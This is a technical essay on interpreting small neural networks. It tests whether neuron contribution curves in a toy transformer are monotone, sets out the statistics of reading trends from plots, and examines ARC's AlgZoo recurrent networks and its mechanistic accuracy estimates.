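The hand-built network proves that a one-layer transformer can implement the rule with a rising Y curve, but not that Casper's network does so. Goldstein's own comparison suggested that it does not. A linear classifier applied to the residual stream after attention could predict the answer of Casper's network on 85.2 per cent of pairs, but that of the hand-built network on only 75.5 per cent. After Goldstein changed how x and y combine in the hand-built network's attention layer, the second figure rose to 84.0 per cent.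 However, Goldstein made the change after seeing the gap, and many other designs might come as close to Casper's network. Goldstein ended the weekend "slightly less confident" in the hypothesis.

Even in this idealised network, the X curves are monotone only on selected rows. The neurons for the line x + y = 133 receive a contribution that rises steadily with x on the rows that switch at that line. On every other row they receive a filler value that keeps them from interfering. If the trained network works similarly, there is no reason to expect its full X curves to be smooth.

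Goldstein also used the hand-built network to study why the trained network makes its mistakes near the curved boundaries, a question Casper had called unsolved. Goldstein suspected that the trained network never quite learns to count in y, so its Y curve rises unevenly. Adding random noise to the straight Y curve produced errors near the boundaries, though Goldstein called the experiment unscientific and the resemblance to the trained network's errors mixed. The result is weak evidence, because noise in almost any quantity that a network compares with a threshold will cause errors near that threshold. With their own explanation, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn similarly found that the pairs that average attention gets wrong lie close to the threshold of α or of β.

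### Interpolation or algorithm

Casper marked the transformer puzzle as solved with an asterisk, because Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had explained how the network worked but had not recovered the program. They had argued that nobody could reasonably expect to recover it. Casper concluded that the network labels a pair by interpolating from nearby pairs in its training data rather than by following a coherent internal algorithm. He took this as a warning to researchers who hope to find neat programs inside networks or to learn about the world by studying networks.

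He did not withdraw the warning after RGRGRG's post. In a comment he called the case for the new structure compelling, and he added the post to the challenge's page, but he treated the two explanations as an interesting contrast and did not choose between them. RGRGRG replied that the network could be both interpolating and following an algorithm. It might recognise the kinds of row in an orderly way and still find the switching points by matching them to nearby examples. This fits the evidence fairly well, since the signs of the X curves match the kinds of row much more cleanly than the slopes match the boundaries.

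Small networks also commonly have more than one good explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports an experiment on networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough for every candidate explanation to be listed. Each network had several circuits that reproduced its behaviour and several algorithms that passed causal tests.

RGRGRG had hoped for clearer curves, and conjectured that with more training and more data the rough trends would become monotone curves that fit together along the rule's boundaries "like puzzle pieces". In the comments, RGRGRG suggested testing this by training the same network for longer, or on all 12,769 pairs instead of half, and plotting the curves again, but was not sure of carrying out either experiment.

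## Plotting the curves and testing what the eye sees

Neuron 397 gave the least certain result of RGRGRG's four neurons in the labelling transformer. Its X curve looked vaguely decreasing instead of gently rising on the rows where the neuron should switch off at the boundary y² = 600√x. There are only fifteen such rows, spread between 41 and 103, so the doubt concerns fifteen highlighted points on a jagged line of 113.

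The weights and the average attention determine the heights of the fifteen points exactly, and a computer needs only 14 comparisons to check whether the points rise throughout. They don't, so someone has to decide how many exceptions a curve can have and still count as "roughly" rising, and how the curve is plotted can affect that decision either way.

### How plotting choices change the curve

Suppose a curve rises by one unit across the full width of a square plot. If the vertical axis covers two units, the curve climbs at about 27 degrees. If the axis covers 40 units, it climbs at less than 2 degrees, and most readers would call it flat. An analyst who plots many neurons on one scale will therefore see a nearly flat curve for every neuron with small contributions. Software that fits the axis to each curve separately will show a visible slope even when the contribution is too small to matter.

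Stretching the plot sideways flattens a curve in the same way. In *Eye Fitting Straight Lines in the Modern Era*, Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas (2022) recount William Cleveland's finding that points look more strongly correlated when they form a denser cloud, and his advice to choose proportions that put curves near 45 degrees. These proportions make slopes easier to compare within a plot, but they also make a tiny trend look as steep as a large one. For a ReLU neuron, a horizontal line at the height where the neuron starts to fire is useful because it gives the reader a scale tied to the network's behavior.

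Smoothing can remove every exception to monotonicity. For example, the heights 1, 3, 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 8 fall twice, but averaging each run of three neighbours gives 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6.67, which never falls. Smoothing causes another problem in Casper's task, where neighbouring rows can be of different kinds. A moving average over neuron 397's X curve would mix the rows that the neuron handles with those it must ignore.

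The range also matters. The function ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) rises between x = 0 and x = 1 and then falls, so a plot that covers only one side of x = 1 makes it look monotonic. Researchers often restrict the range in a similar way by looking only at the inputs that activate a neuron most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured what this leaves out in ResNet-50, an older image classifier. They silenced its neurons one at a time and recorded the change in the network's accuracy and loss on each image. On average, the 0.2 per cent of images that activated a neuron most accounted for about 1.5 per cent of its total impact, and the top 10 per cent accounted for 31 per cent. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. The study did not test whether curves rise or fall, but its results are a good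 reason to plot the whole range before concentrating on the highest activations.

Highlighting a subset is the riskiest choice, because an analyst who picks the points after looking at the curve can always find a trend. A theorem of Erdős and Szekeres implies that any 113 distinct heights, in any order, include eleven that rise from left to right or eleven that fall. Mask 9, on which neuron 877's curve roughly rises, happens to have eleven rows. In a random shuffle of 113 heights, the longest perfectly rising selection has about 17 points on average. This objection does not apply to RGRGRG's masks, because they come from the labelling rule, but it would apply to a mask that someone adjusted until the curve looked better.

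*Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) discusses charts that show real data in one colour and simulated random data in another. The colour difference already makes the real data look different, so the chart can't test whether a viewer would have told the two apart without it. Similarly, red points on a blue line look like a group whether or not their heights have anything in common.

### How well people judge trends

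None of the experiments on trend perception used curves from neural networks, so their relevance to neuron 397 is an inference. In *Regression by Eye*, Correll and Heer (2017) ran three online experiments with several kinds of chart. In the first, participants estimated the slope of straight trends, the curvature of quadratic ones and the amplitude of waves. In the second, they estimated where the trend met the vertical axis, and in the third, they estimated only slopes. The participants' estimates were accurate for many standard charts, but outliers and drawing the data as bars pulled them away from the least-squares line, the line with the smallest total squared vertical distance to the points.

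A much larger experiment tested direction alone. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *Trend judgment as a perceptual building block of graphicacy and mathematics*, showed 3,943 adults a series of 112 scatterplots for a tenth of a second each and asked whether each one went up or down. The plots combined seven slopes, four levels of noise and four numbers of points, from 6 to 66. The answers closely followed the t-value, the number that a statistician would compute to test for a linear trend:

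t = r √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²),

where n is the number of points and r is their correlation. Once the researchers knew t, the noise and the number of points added almost nothing to their predictions. They found the same pattern, with less precise answers, in 27 six-year-olds who had not yet met graphs at school and in 87 Himba people in Namibia, most of whom had no schooling.

This is encouraging for anyone who reads curves by eye, but less so for neuron 397. Participants had to answer "up" or "down" even when the underlying slope was zero, so the experiment does not show whether people recognise a flat curve. Ciccione and colleagues also measured how sharply each person's answers changed with t, and this varied sixteenfold across the middle 95 per cent of participants, from 0.20 to 3.18. One reader's impression of fifteen points is therefore weak evidence, particularly when t is small. A correlation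 of 0.3 among fifteen points gives a t of only 1.1, about half of what a conventional test requires.

Knowing what to expect may not help either. *Beware of Validation by Eye* (2024) compared people who fitted a line to a scatterplot with people who judged whether a line already drawn on it was correct. The second group was less accurate, and both groups tended to favour slopes that were too steep. RGRGRG was in a position closer to the second group's, because RGRGRG already knew from the labelling rule which slope to look for.

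Scatterplots may also be easier to read than the jagged lines in RGRGRG's post. *Measuring Real World Understanding of Patterns in Data Graphics* (2025) cites earlier work in which changes of direction added more to a line chart's complexity than extra points did. A line joining 113 heights in random order changes direction about 74 times.

### Hiding the real plot among random ones

Even a careful viewer needs to know what patterns chance can produce. *Graphical inference for infovis* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2010) uses the term apophenia for seeing patterns in random noise. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2023) mentions a published analysis in which researchers saw separate groups of genes in a plot, although the groups did not differ in expression.

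The lineup protocol tests whether a pattern stands out from noise. Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, modelled it on police line-ups. The analyst generates random data sets without the pattern, usually 19 of them, plots each the same way as the real data, and puts the real plot at a random place among them. Someone who has not seen the real plot then picks the one that looks most different. If the real data are no different from the random ones, a single viewer picks the real plot with probability 1/20.

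More viewers allow a finer measure. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) defines the p-value as the probability that at least as many viewers would pick the real plot if it were no different from the others. In an example from *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (2014), 12 of 72 viewers picked the real plot, which gave a p-value of 0.0077. If the viewers had chosen independently and at random, the probability of at least 12 picking it would have been about 0.0002. The published p-value is larger, presumably because all the viewers saw the same 20 plots, one of which may attract many viewers by chance.

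For neuron 397, the random plots could keep the fifteen rows and shuffle their heights. Every panel would need the same highlighting, and the analyst would have to remove titles and labels that reveal which plot is real. RGRGRG has already seen the curve, so could not be a viewer, but could still use the Rorschach, another exercise from Buja and colleagues. In it, the analyst looks only at random plots and learns how often they seem to contain a trend.

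A lineup is less sensitive than a numerical test. Li and colleagues collected 7,974 judgments of 1,152 lineups from 443 people. The plots showed residuals, the differences between data and a fitted model, and some contained a curved pattern that the model had missed. In the main comparison, a conventional test rejected the model in 69 per cent of the lineups with such patterns, and viewers rejected it in 32 per cent. The viewers never rejected a model that the test had passed. Li and colleagues prefer the viewers' verdicts because many of the test's extra rejections were for departures too small to matter in practice. That argument doesn't apply to neuron 397, where the expected slope is slight, so a lineup in which nobody found the real plot would be weak evidence about whether the curve rises.

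### Averages that hide direction

Averaging curves before plotting them can also hide their direction. If a contribution rises with slope +1 in half of all cases and falls with slope −1 in the other half, the average curve is flat even though none of the individual curves are.

The two-input neuron from the first section, z = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x + y − 1), does this. Let x run from 0 to 3. If y is −3 in half of the cases, where z = x, and 1 in the other half, where z = −x, the average of z is 0 for every x. The neuron's output, ReLU(z), is x in the first half and 0 in the second, so its average is x/2, a rising line. Neither plot shows that the direction of x's effect depends on y.

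Statisticians know the problem from partial dependence plots. To draw one, an analyst fixes one input at a value, runs the model with every observed setting of the other inputs, averages the results, and repeats this for the next value. Individual conditional expectation curves skip the averaging and show one line for each setting of the other inputs. In the example, the lines would form a sideways V, half going up and half going down. When the lines start at different heights, shifting them to a common starting point makes differences in slope easier to see.

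If a pre-activation has the form f(x) + g(y) + b, all the individual lines are parallel, and their average has the same shape as f. Checking whether the lines are parallel therefore tests whether one contribution curve per input is enough.

RGRGRG's curves use average attention, so they can hide how a neuron's response varies with y. With real attention, neuron 397 would have 113 lines, one for each y, and they might show that its X contribution rises at some values of y and falls at others. Nobody has reported these lines. Casper's task allows every pair of numbers, so the average includes no impossible inputs. With inputs such as age and years in work, a partial dependence plot would also average over people aged 20 with 30 years of employment.

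### Tests of direction

Buja and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to turn the visible features of scatterplots, including monotonicity, into numbers. Two standard measures quantify how monotonic a single curve is, and the heights 1, 3, 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 8 illustrate both.

Kendall's tau compares every pair of points. Eight points form 28 pairs. The point further right is higher in 26 of them and lower in the other two, (3, 2) and (6, 5), which are called inversions. Tau is the difference between these two counts divided by the number of pairs, (26 − 2)/28 = 0.857. It is 1 for a strictly rising curve and −1 for a strictly falling one. Only 35 of the 40,320 possible orders of eight heights have two inversions or fewer, so a random shuffle would produce a tau this high less than once in a thousand times.

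Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing curve closest to the data. It replaces neighbouring values that are out of order with their average, and repeats this until no value is lower than the one before it. Here 3 and 2 both become 2.5, and 6 and 5 both become 5.5. The fit misses four points by 0.5 each, so the squared errors add up to 1. The squared distances of the heights from their mean add up to 42, so R², the share of the variation that the fit explains, is 1 − 1/42 = 0.976.

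The two measures can disagree because tau ignores the size of a fall. The heights 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 100, 7 contain one inversion and have a tau of 0.929, higher than before, but R² drops to 0.47. R² also needs a comparison with chance, because the fitted curve is chosen to match the data. A rising fit to eight randomly shuffled heights explains about a quarter of the variation on average, and trying a falling fit too and keeping the better one raises that average.

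A curve can also have a significant tau without rising throughout. The heights 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 7, 6 have a tau of 0.786 and a p-value of about 0.003, yet the curve falls in its last two steps. The test rejects only the hypothesis that the order is random.

The direction to test has to be chosen independently of the curve. Buja and colleagues warn against noticing a pattern in a plot and then "confirming" it with a test designed for that pattern on the same data. The labelling rule supplies a direction for neuron 397, so RGRGRG could test for a rise. Testing for a fall because the points seemed to fall would be the mistake they describe. If either direction counts, tau for fifteen points has to exceed about 0.39 in absolute value to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

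### Smooth curves and flat curves

The comparison with random shuffles assumes that any order of the heights is equally likely under chance. This is reasonable for a jagged curve but fails for a smooth one. For example, a curve of 113 points that takes a random step up or down from each point to the next has no built-in direction, but it usually ends some way above or below its start. Its tau is typically about 0.5 in one direction or the other, however long the curve is. Shuffled heights would give a tau beyond 0.125 in either direction only one time in 20, so the permutation test finds a "trend" in most such curves. This happens because shuffling removes the smoothness, which can produce a large tau on its own.

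One remedy is to shift the whole curve along the axis, wrapping the part that runs off the end back to the beginning. This keeps neighbouring heights together except at the join. There are only 113 possible positions, so the p-value can't be smaller than about 0.009. A more direct remedy is to retrain the network from different random starting weights and check whether neurons with the same role have curves in the same direction. The problem is less of a concern for the fifteen points of neuron 397, because they come from a jagged curve and most are several rows apart.

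Showing that a curve is flat requires a different kind of test, called an equivalence test. A tau near zero isn't enough, because the points may be too few and too scattered to reveal a slope. In an equivalence test, the analyst first sets a margin, the largest slope in either direction that would still count as flat. The curve counts as flat only if the 90 per cent confidence interval for its slope lies entirely within that margin.

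The rule gives a margin for testing whether neuron 397's X curve is flat. If the Y curve falls by one unit per column, the X curve should rise by about a quarter of a unit per row, so a useful test of flatness has to exclude a slope of that size. With the fifteen rows in question, and independent scatter around a straight line, an estimated slope of exactly zero would exclude that slope only if the scatter had a standard deviation below about ten units, which is how far the Y curve falls over ten columns. With more scatter, neither "flat" nor "rising" would be supported, and RGRGRG's question marks would be the right entry in the table.

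### Testing 2,048 curves

The transformer has 1,024 neurons with two curves each, so testing them all takes 2,048 tests. At the 5 per cent level, about 102 of the curves would show a trend even if every curve were a random shuffle. Plots of the clearest few would look convincing but would not be evidence that the trends are real.

Buja and colleagues describe the usual responses. The strictest keeps the chance of even one false trend at 5 per cent. The simplest way to do this, the Bonferroni correction, divides that 5 per cent by the number of tests, so each curve needs a p-value below 0.000024. Eight points can never reach that, because even a perfectly rising order has a 1 in 40,320 probability, or 0.000025, of arising by chance. A milder option controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false trends among those reported. An analyst who reports 200 trends at a rate of 5 per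 cent should expect about ten to be false.

Testing several masks makes the problem worse, since each new mask adds another 1,024 X curves. The curves are also unlikely to be independent. If most of them are mixtures of the two shared curves that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's analysis suggests, an accidental trend in one shared curve will appear in hundreds of neurons at once. The expected number of false trends is still 102, but the actual number could be close to zero or several times 102.

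### Whether a dip crosses the firing threshold

All these measures give a fall in the curve the same weight wherever it occurs. For a ReLU neuron, a fall matters most at the height where the neuron switches on. If the pre-activation is f(x) + g(y) + b, the neuron fires when f(x) is greater than c = −b − g(y), which is fixed for each y. A dip from height p down to height q turns the neuron off only if q ≤ c < p.

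With the heights 1, 3, 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 8, three values of c give:

| Threshold c | Firing pattern from left to right | Dip that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | off, on, off, on, on, on, on, on | 3 to 2 |
| 4.5 | off, off, off, off, on, on, on, on | none |
| 5.5 | off, off, off, off, on, off, on, on | 6 to 5 |

At c = 4.5, the neuron switches on once and stays on, as it would if the curve never dipped. The first dip has no effect because the neuron is off on both sides of it. The second dip lowers the output from 1.5 to 0.5 without switching the neuron off. Later layers receive that smaller number, so a deep dip above the threshold can still change the network's answer, but we have to run the network to see whether it does.

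Since c depends on y, a dip can be harmless in one column but harmful in another. An analyst can list c for all 113 values of y and count how many fall inside a dip. If none do, the curve can be treated as rising when determining when the neuron fires, whatever its tau. This check needs no p-value because it uses the exact weights.

It also makes the doubt about neuron 397 testable. In each of the fifteen rows, the neuron should fire on the left and stop at some column. If its X contribution rises as the rule requires, the stopping column should move about 16 columns to the right between row 41 and row 103. If the stopping column doesn't move, the contribution is flat as far as firing is concerned. The test requires running the network with its real attention on the 1,695 pairs in those rows, and the result would not depend on the scale of a plot or on the averaging behind RGRGRG's curves.

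## Small recurrent networks that find the second-largest number

In Casper's transformer, the embeddings allow jagged contribution curves and the attention makes the curves approximate. A network that takes plain numbers and has no attention avoids both problems. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to explain the behaviour of neural networks well enough to predict it, published several networks of this kind in January 2026. They are part of *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. ARC released the collection because it thinks researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous networks and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones.

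ARC does not ask whether contributions rise or fall. The derivations of direction below are additions to its analysis.

### One number at a time

ARC has spent most of its time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The numbers come from the standard normal distribution, and positions start at zero, so the answer for 0.3, 1.2, −0.5 is position 0.

These networks are recurrent, which means that they read one number at a time and carry a memory from each step to the next. The memory, called the hidden state, is the list of outputs of the network's neurons, and it starts at zero. At each step,

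new state = ReLU(W × old state + w × new number).

Here w contains one input weight for each neuron, and W contains a recurrent weight from every neuron to every neuron. The network has no biases. After the last number, output weights turn the hidden state into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer.

With d neurons and n numbers, there are d input weights, d² recurrent weights and nd output weights. ARC's post discusses three sizes:

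| Neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% |

### Direction at the second step

After the first number, x₀, neuron j outputs ReLU(wⱼx₀). When the second number, x₁, arrives, the pre-activation of neuron i is

zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ ReLU(wⱼx₀) + wᵢx₁.

This has the form f(x₀) + g(x₁), so each number has its own contribution curve. The curve for x₁ is a straight line with slope wᵢ. The curve for x₀ depends on which neurons were on after the first step. Neuron j was on if wⱼx₀ was positive, so positive values of x₀ turn on the neurons with positive input weights, and negative values turn on those with negative input weights. Because there are no biases, nothing else changes as x₀ moves along one side of zero. On each side,

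slope of zᵢ in x₀ = sum of Wᵢⱼwⱼ over the neurons j that are on.

The curve is therefore two straight lines that meet at zero, and their two slopes describe it completely. The contribution is monotone if the slopes have the same sign, and has a peak or a valley at zero if they have opposite signs.

Take two neurons, A with input weight 1 and B with input weight −1. The contribution of x₀ to a second-step pre-activation depends on the recurrent weights from A and B:

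| Weights from A and B | Slope for x₀ < 0 | Slope for x₀ > 0 | Contribution of x₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 1 × (−1) = −1 | −1 × 1 = −1 | −x₀, which falls throughout |
| −1 and −1 | −1 × (−1) = 1 | −1 × 1 = −1 | minus the absolute value of x₀, which rises and then falls |

An analyst who tried only positive numbers would see the same falling line in both cases.

From the third step on, as in any deeper layer, the curves no longer separate, and the slope in x₀ can depend on x₁.

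### The 10-parameter network

The smallest network has two neurons and reads two numbers, so the second-step formula covers it completely. ARC rescales the neurons, without changing what the network computes, so that the input weights are 1 for A and −1 for B. After this rescaling, each neuron in the trained network has a recurrent weight from itself between −1 and 0, and a weight from the other neuron of at least 1.

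For A, the slope in x₀ is between −1 and 0 when x₀ is positive and −1 or less when x₀ is negative, so the contribution of x₀ falls as x₀ increases. For B, both slopes are positive, so the contribution rises.

| Neuron | Contribution of x₀ | Contribution of x₁ | Position whose score it raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | falling | rising | 0 |
| B | rising | falling | 1 |

Neuron A tends to be on when x₁ is larger than x₀, and it pushes the output toward position 0. Neuron B tends to be on when x₀ is larger, and it pushes the output toward position 1. Both effects are correct because the second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one.

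Let Δ be the score for position 1 minus the score for position 0. ARC proves that Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ on every linear region, with a₀ and a₁ both positive. Δ therefore rises with x₀ and falls with x₁ everywhere.

This fact alone guarantees an accuracy above 75 per cent. At (0, 0), Δ is zero. If x₀ is positive and x₁ is negative, Δ must be positive, which is correct, and the opposite case works the same way. These two cases make up half of all pairs. When both numbers are positive, Δ changes sign along a single ray from the origin. The ray should lie on the diagonal x₀ = x₁, but even if it lay close to one of the axes, the network would still get about half of these pairs right. The same is true when both numbers are negative.

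The rest of the accuracy comes from the sizes of the weights. In four of the six linear regions, only one neuron is on, and it gives the correct answer. In the other two, which surround the diagonal, both neurons are on and push the output in opposite directions. ARC found that a₀ and a₁ are equal there to within about one part in 2,048. The network's dividing line therefore almost coincides with the diagonal, and the gap between them contains about one pair in 13,000, very close to the error rate ARC measured.

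Direction cannot replace this check, as a small change to one weight shows. Suppose A's recurrent weight from itself is −0.5, B's weight from A is 1.5, and the two neurons affect the scores equally. When both numbers are positive and both neurons are on, A's pre-activation is x₁ − 0.5x₀ and B's is 1.5x₀ − x₁. Then Δ is proportional to 2x₀ − 2x₁, which is exactly right. If the 1.5 becomes 1.7, Δ becomes proportional to 2.2x₀ − 2x₁, and the network gets the pair (1, 1.05) wrong. This change makes the network get about 0.8 per cent of all pairs wrong, although every direction in the table stays the same.

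ARC also used its analysis to hand-build a version that is always right. Each neuron has a recurrent weight of −1 to itself and 1 to the other neuron, so A computes x₁ − x₀ and B computes x₀ − x₁.

### An explanation as an estimate

ARC has an unusually strict standard for explaining why a network performs well. The explanation must provide a *mechanistic estimate*, which is a figure for the network's accuracy deduced from its weights rather than measured by running it on examples. For a network that chooses among ten positions, 10 per cent would be a very crude mechanistic estimate.

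One of ARC's two ways of judging such estimates is to compare their mean squared error with that of random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat on small networks because each run takes so little computation. One run of the 432-parameter network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 1,000 runs take about 2.9 million and would typically estimate its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate that uses the same number of multiplications has to come at least as close. Since a single estimate could be close by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered networks.

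The other measure, surprise accounting, is in bits of information. It adds bits for each fact about the weights that the explanation relies on and that could easily have been otherwise, and more bits if the network's accuracy is still surprising given the explanation. ARC considers the network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it.

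For the 10-parameter network, ARC counts 14 bits for the signs of the weights and the sizes of the recurrent ones, 4 for comparing a₀ with a₁ in the regions where one neuron is on, and 22 for their near-equality in the other two regions. The total is 40, which ARC thinks plausibly matches the optimisation. The 4 bits look redundant, because with only one neuron on, the ratio of a₀ to a₁ is the size of one recurrent weight, and ARC had already compared each of those sizes with 1. Dropping them would reduce the total to 36 without affecting the conclusion.

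Only 10 of these bits specify the signs, which determine the directions. More than half of the bits specify the balance of a₀ and a₁, which cannot be inferred from the directions.

The tests of Casper's transformer involved running the network and counting answers, which doesn't qualify as an explanation under ARC's standard, however high the score. But a description can be correct and useful without yielding an estimate, and even an accurate estimate may not help anyone picture what the network does. ARC partly concedes this when it describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

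### Three numbers and 32 parameters

With three numbers, the task is no longer monotone. If the other two numbers are 0 and 1, x₀ is the second-largest only when it lies between them. As x₀ increases, the score for position 0 must rise above the others and then fall below them. No network can do this well if each score difference only rises or only falls with x₀. Directions still hold within each linear region, but an explanation must also account for the regions.

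Checking every region separately soon becomes impractical. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and checking them would eventually take more bits than the weights contain. ARC considers checking every region inadequate even for the 32-parameter network, so it uses approximate symmetries to treat several cases as one. For example, the second-largest of three numbers is the middle one, and it is still the middle one if all three change sign. A network that respected this symmetry would need only half as many checks.

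Notes by Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, give two mechanistic estimates for this network that use different symmetries and amounts of computation. ARC reports that it can roughly match sampling, and believes it understands the network more or less fully, though it is less sure of this than it is for the 10-parameter network. It also built an improved version by hand that is 99.99 per cent accurate, compared with 98.5 per cent for the trained network. The hand-built version is good evidence that ARC understands a way to do the task with this architecture. The estimates are better evidence about the trained network, because they also have to account for that network's mistakes.

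### Running maxima in the 432-parameter network

The largest of the three networks has 16 neurons and reads ten numbers, so every answer depends on 160 on/off states. ARC gave up on checking regions and looked for neurons that form small, nearly separate circuits. It found one in neurons 2 and 4. After rescaling, and ignoring weak connections, they follow the rules

new neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4),
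new neuron 4 = ReLU(new number − neuron 2 − neuron 4).

The sum of neurons 2 and 4 is the largest number so far, or zero if no number has been positive. For example, in the sequence 1, 3, 2, neuron 2 is 0 and neuron 4 is 1 after the 1. After the 3, neuron 2 is 1, the previous sum, and neuron 4 is 3 − 1 = 2. After the 2, neuron 2 is 3 and neuron 4 is 0, because 2 does not exceed the previous maximum.

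Three other neurons build on this circuit. In each case, the neuron subtracts the newest number from a maximum over earlier ones:

| Neuron | Earlier numbers in its maximum |
|---|---|
| 7 | all of them |
| 6 | all except the one just before the newest |
| 1 | all except the one two places before the newest |

ARC calls the last two "leave-one-out maxima". They are useful because omitting a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number.

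All five neurons have monotone pre-activations in ARC's approximation. For neurons 1, 6 and 7, the pre-activation falls as the newest number increases and never falls as an earlier one increases. The directions are reversed for neuron 4, and neuron 2's pre-activation never falls as any number increases. Neuron 1 is monotone even though its paths have different signs. It adds the outputs of neurons 2, 4 and 6 from the previous step and subtracts that of neuron 7. Increasing the previous number can lower neuron 6's output, which lowers neuron 1, but neuron 7's output then falls by the same amount and cancels the effect.

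However, the directions leave out most of what makes this a good explanation. A neuron that summed all the positive numbers so far would also rise with each of them, but it would be useless for finding the maximum. The recurrent weights show that these neurons compute maxima, which one could not infer from a list of rising and falling curves.

ARC extended the idea to a hand-built network with 22 neurons that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and reaches 99 per cent accuracy, but ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those of the hand-built one. The other 11 neurons of the trained network are mostly densely connected, so they do not split into small circuits. ARC also ignored many weak connections, and the resulting errors grow as the analysis moves to more complex neurons. Most importantly, knowing roughly what five neurons compute did not give ARC an accuracy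 estimate that could compete with sampling. ARC has made this an open challenge and says it would consider a solution for most of the larger AlgZoo networks a major research breakthrough.

### Attempts by outside readers

The post drew several attempts from readers. One of them modelled neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. For each, the reader approximated the part of the pre-activation that comes from the hidden state as

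a(δ) × M + b(δ) × max(S, 0),

where M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest, and δ is how long ago the largest one appeared. The fit explained 99.2 per cent of the variance, though closer to 95 per cent on some subsets, as the reader reported in a comment on ARC's *AlgZoo*.

ARC's formulas already imply this pattern for three of the four neurons, at least when M is positive. The maximum in neuron 6 omits the number just before the newest, so the neuron receives S if that number was the largest so far and M otherwise. This means a and b should switch between 0 and 1 as δ changes. Neuron 1 should switch one step later, and neuron 7 should always receive M. The fit supports ARC's account of these three neurons and suggests that neuron 8 behaves similarly. The reader called the fit far from a complete explanation because it did not show how the weights produce the pattern for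 all four neurons or how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

Martin Keane looked at the whole network. He set all the inputs except the two largest to zero, which raised the accuracy to 100 per cent and made the behaviour of the neurons easier to see. He divided most of them into comparators, wave neurons and bridge neurons, and treated neurons 2, 4 and 9 as special cases. Silencing almost any neuron sharply reduced the accuracy, so ARC's five neurons can't account for most of the network's accuracy on their own.

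ReLU clips the comparators, or sets them to zero, in regular patterns. If the largest number comes first, the pattern of clipped neurons is different for each possible gap between it and the second-largest. If the second-largest comes first, all the comparators are clipped when the largest arrives. Keane described neuron 7 as a fairly pure comparison with the running maximum, which agrees with ARC's formula.

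Fixed clipping patterns make directions easy to read, because each pattern gives a linear region. In Keane's calculation, each neuron's pre-activation when the second of the two numbers arrives is

(a weight that depends on the gap) × first number + (input weight) × second number.

The signs of those two weights give the directions. A neuron's pre-activation may rise with the first number at one gap and fall with it at another, so an analyst would need a separate curve for each gap.

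Keane then studied how the hidden state represents positions and found that it moves along a spiral as the steps pass, and that the output weights convert its angle into a position. A correction about a quarter as large distinguishes sequences in which the largest number comes first from those in which the second-largest does. This correction adds one term for each number's position, so it resembles a sum of contribution curves. But its inputs are positions in the sequence rather than the numbers themselves, so it does not show whether anything rises with a number's size.

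Someone asked in reply whether Keane could turn the argument into a mechanistic estimate, that is, deduce these correlations from the weights instead of observing them. He worked out which neurons are on at each step and multiplied the remaining weights together, which gave one linear map for each placement of the two numbers. When the second-largest number came first, a single direction accounted for 87 to 93 per cent of the variance in the scores. He was not sure that this was what he had been asked to do, and he gave no accuracy figure.

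His analysis was possible because he simplified the input to two non-zero numbers. The network makes no mistakes on such inputs, so its errors on ordinary sequences must come from the other eight numbers, which the simplification sets to zero. Estimating the 95.3 per cent figure therefore requires predicting how often those eight numbers change a clipping pattern or shift the scores enough to change the answer.

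### Estimates for random networks

Later in 2026, ARC made progress on a different kind of network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studied feedforward networks with random, untrained weights. Its method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, tracking the means and covariances of the neurons' values and, optionally, higher-order quantities that measure how far the distribution is from Gaussian. It then calculates the average output from the last layer's distribution, without running the network on any examples.

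For ReLU networks with 256 neurons in each layer, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also proved an advantage for sufficiently wide networks of fixed depth, but the proof covers polynomial activation functions, not ReLU.

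The 432-parameter network differs from these in every respect that seems to matter. It is only 16 neurons wide, it applies the same recurrent weights at every step, and its weights are trained. Wu and colleagues list narrow networks, very deep networks and non-independent weights as open problems, and call trained networks a key challenge. They expect that an estimate for a trained network will need information about how training proceeded, to separate the structure in the weights from the randomness.

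They nevertheless conjecture that, given such information, a mechanistic estimate can match any other estimation method. ARC's returning executive director writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that good explanations of trained networks very likely exist, but he puts the chance that finding them is tractable at "less than 50-50".

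## GPT-2 comparing years, and activation functions other than ReLU

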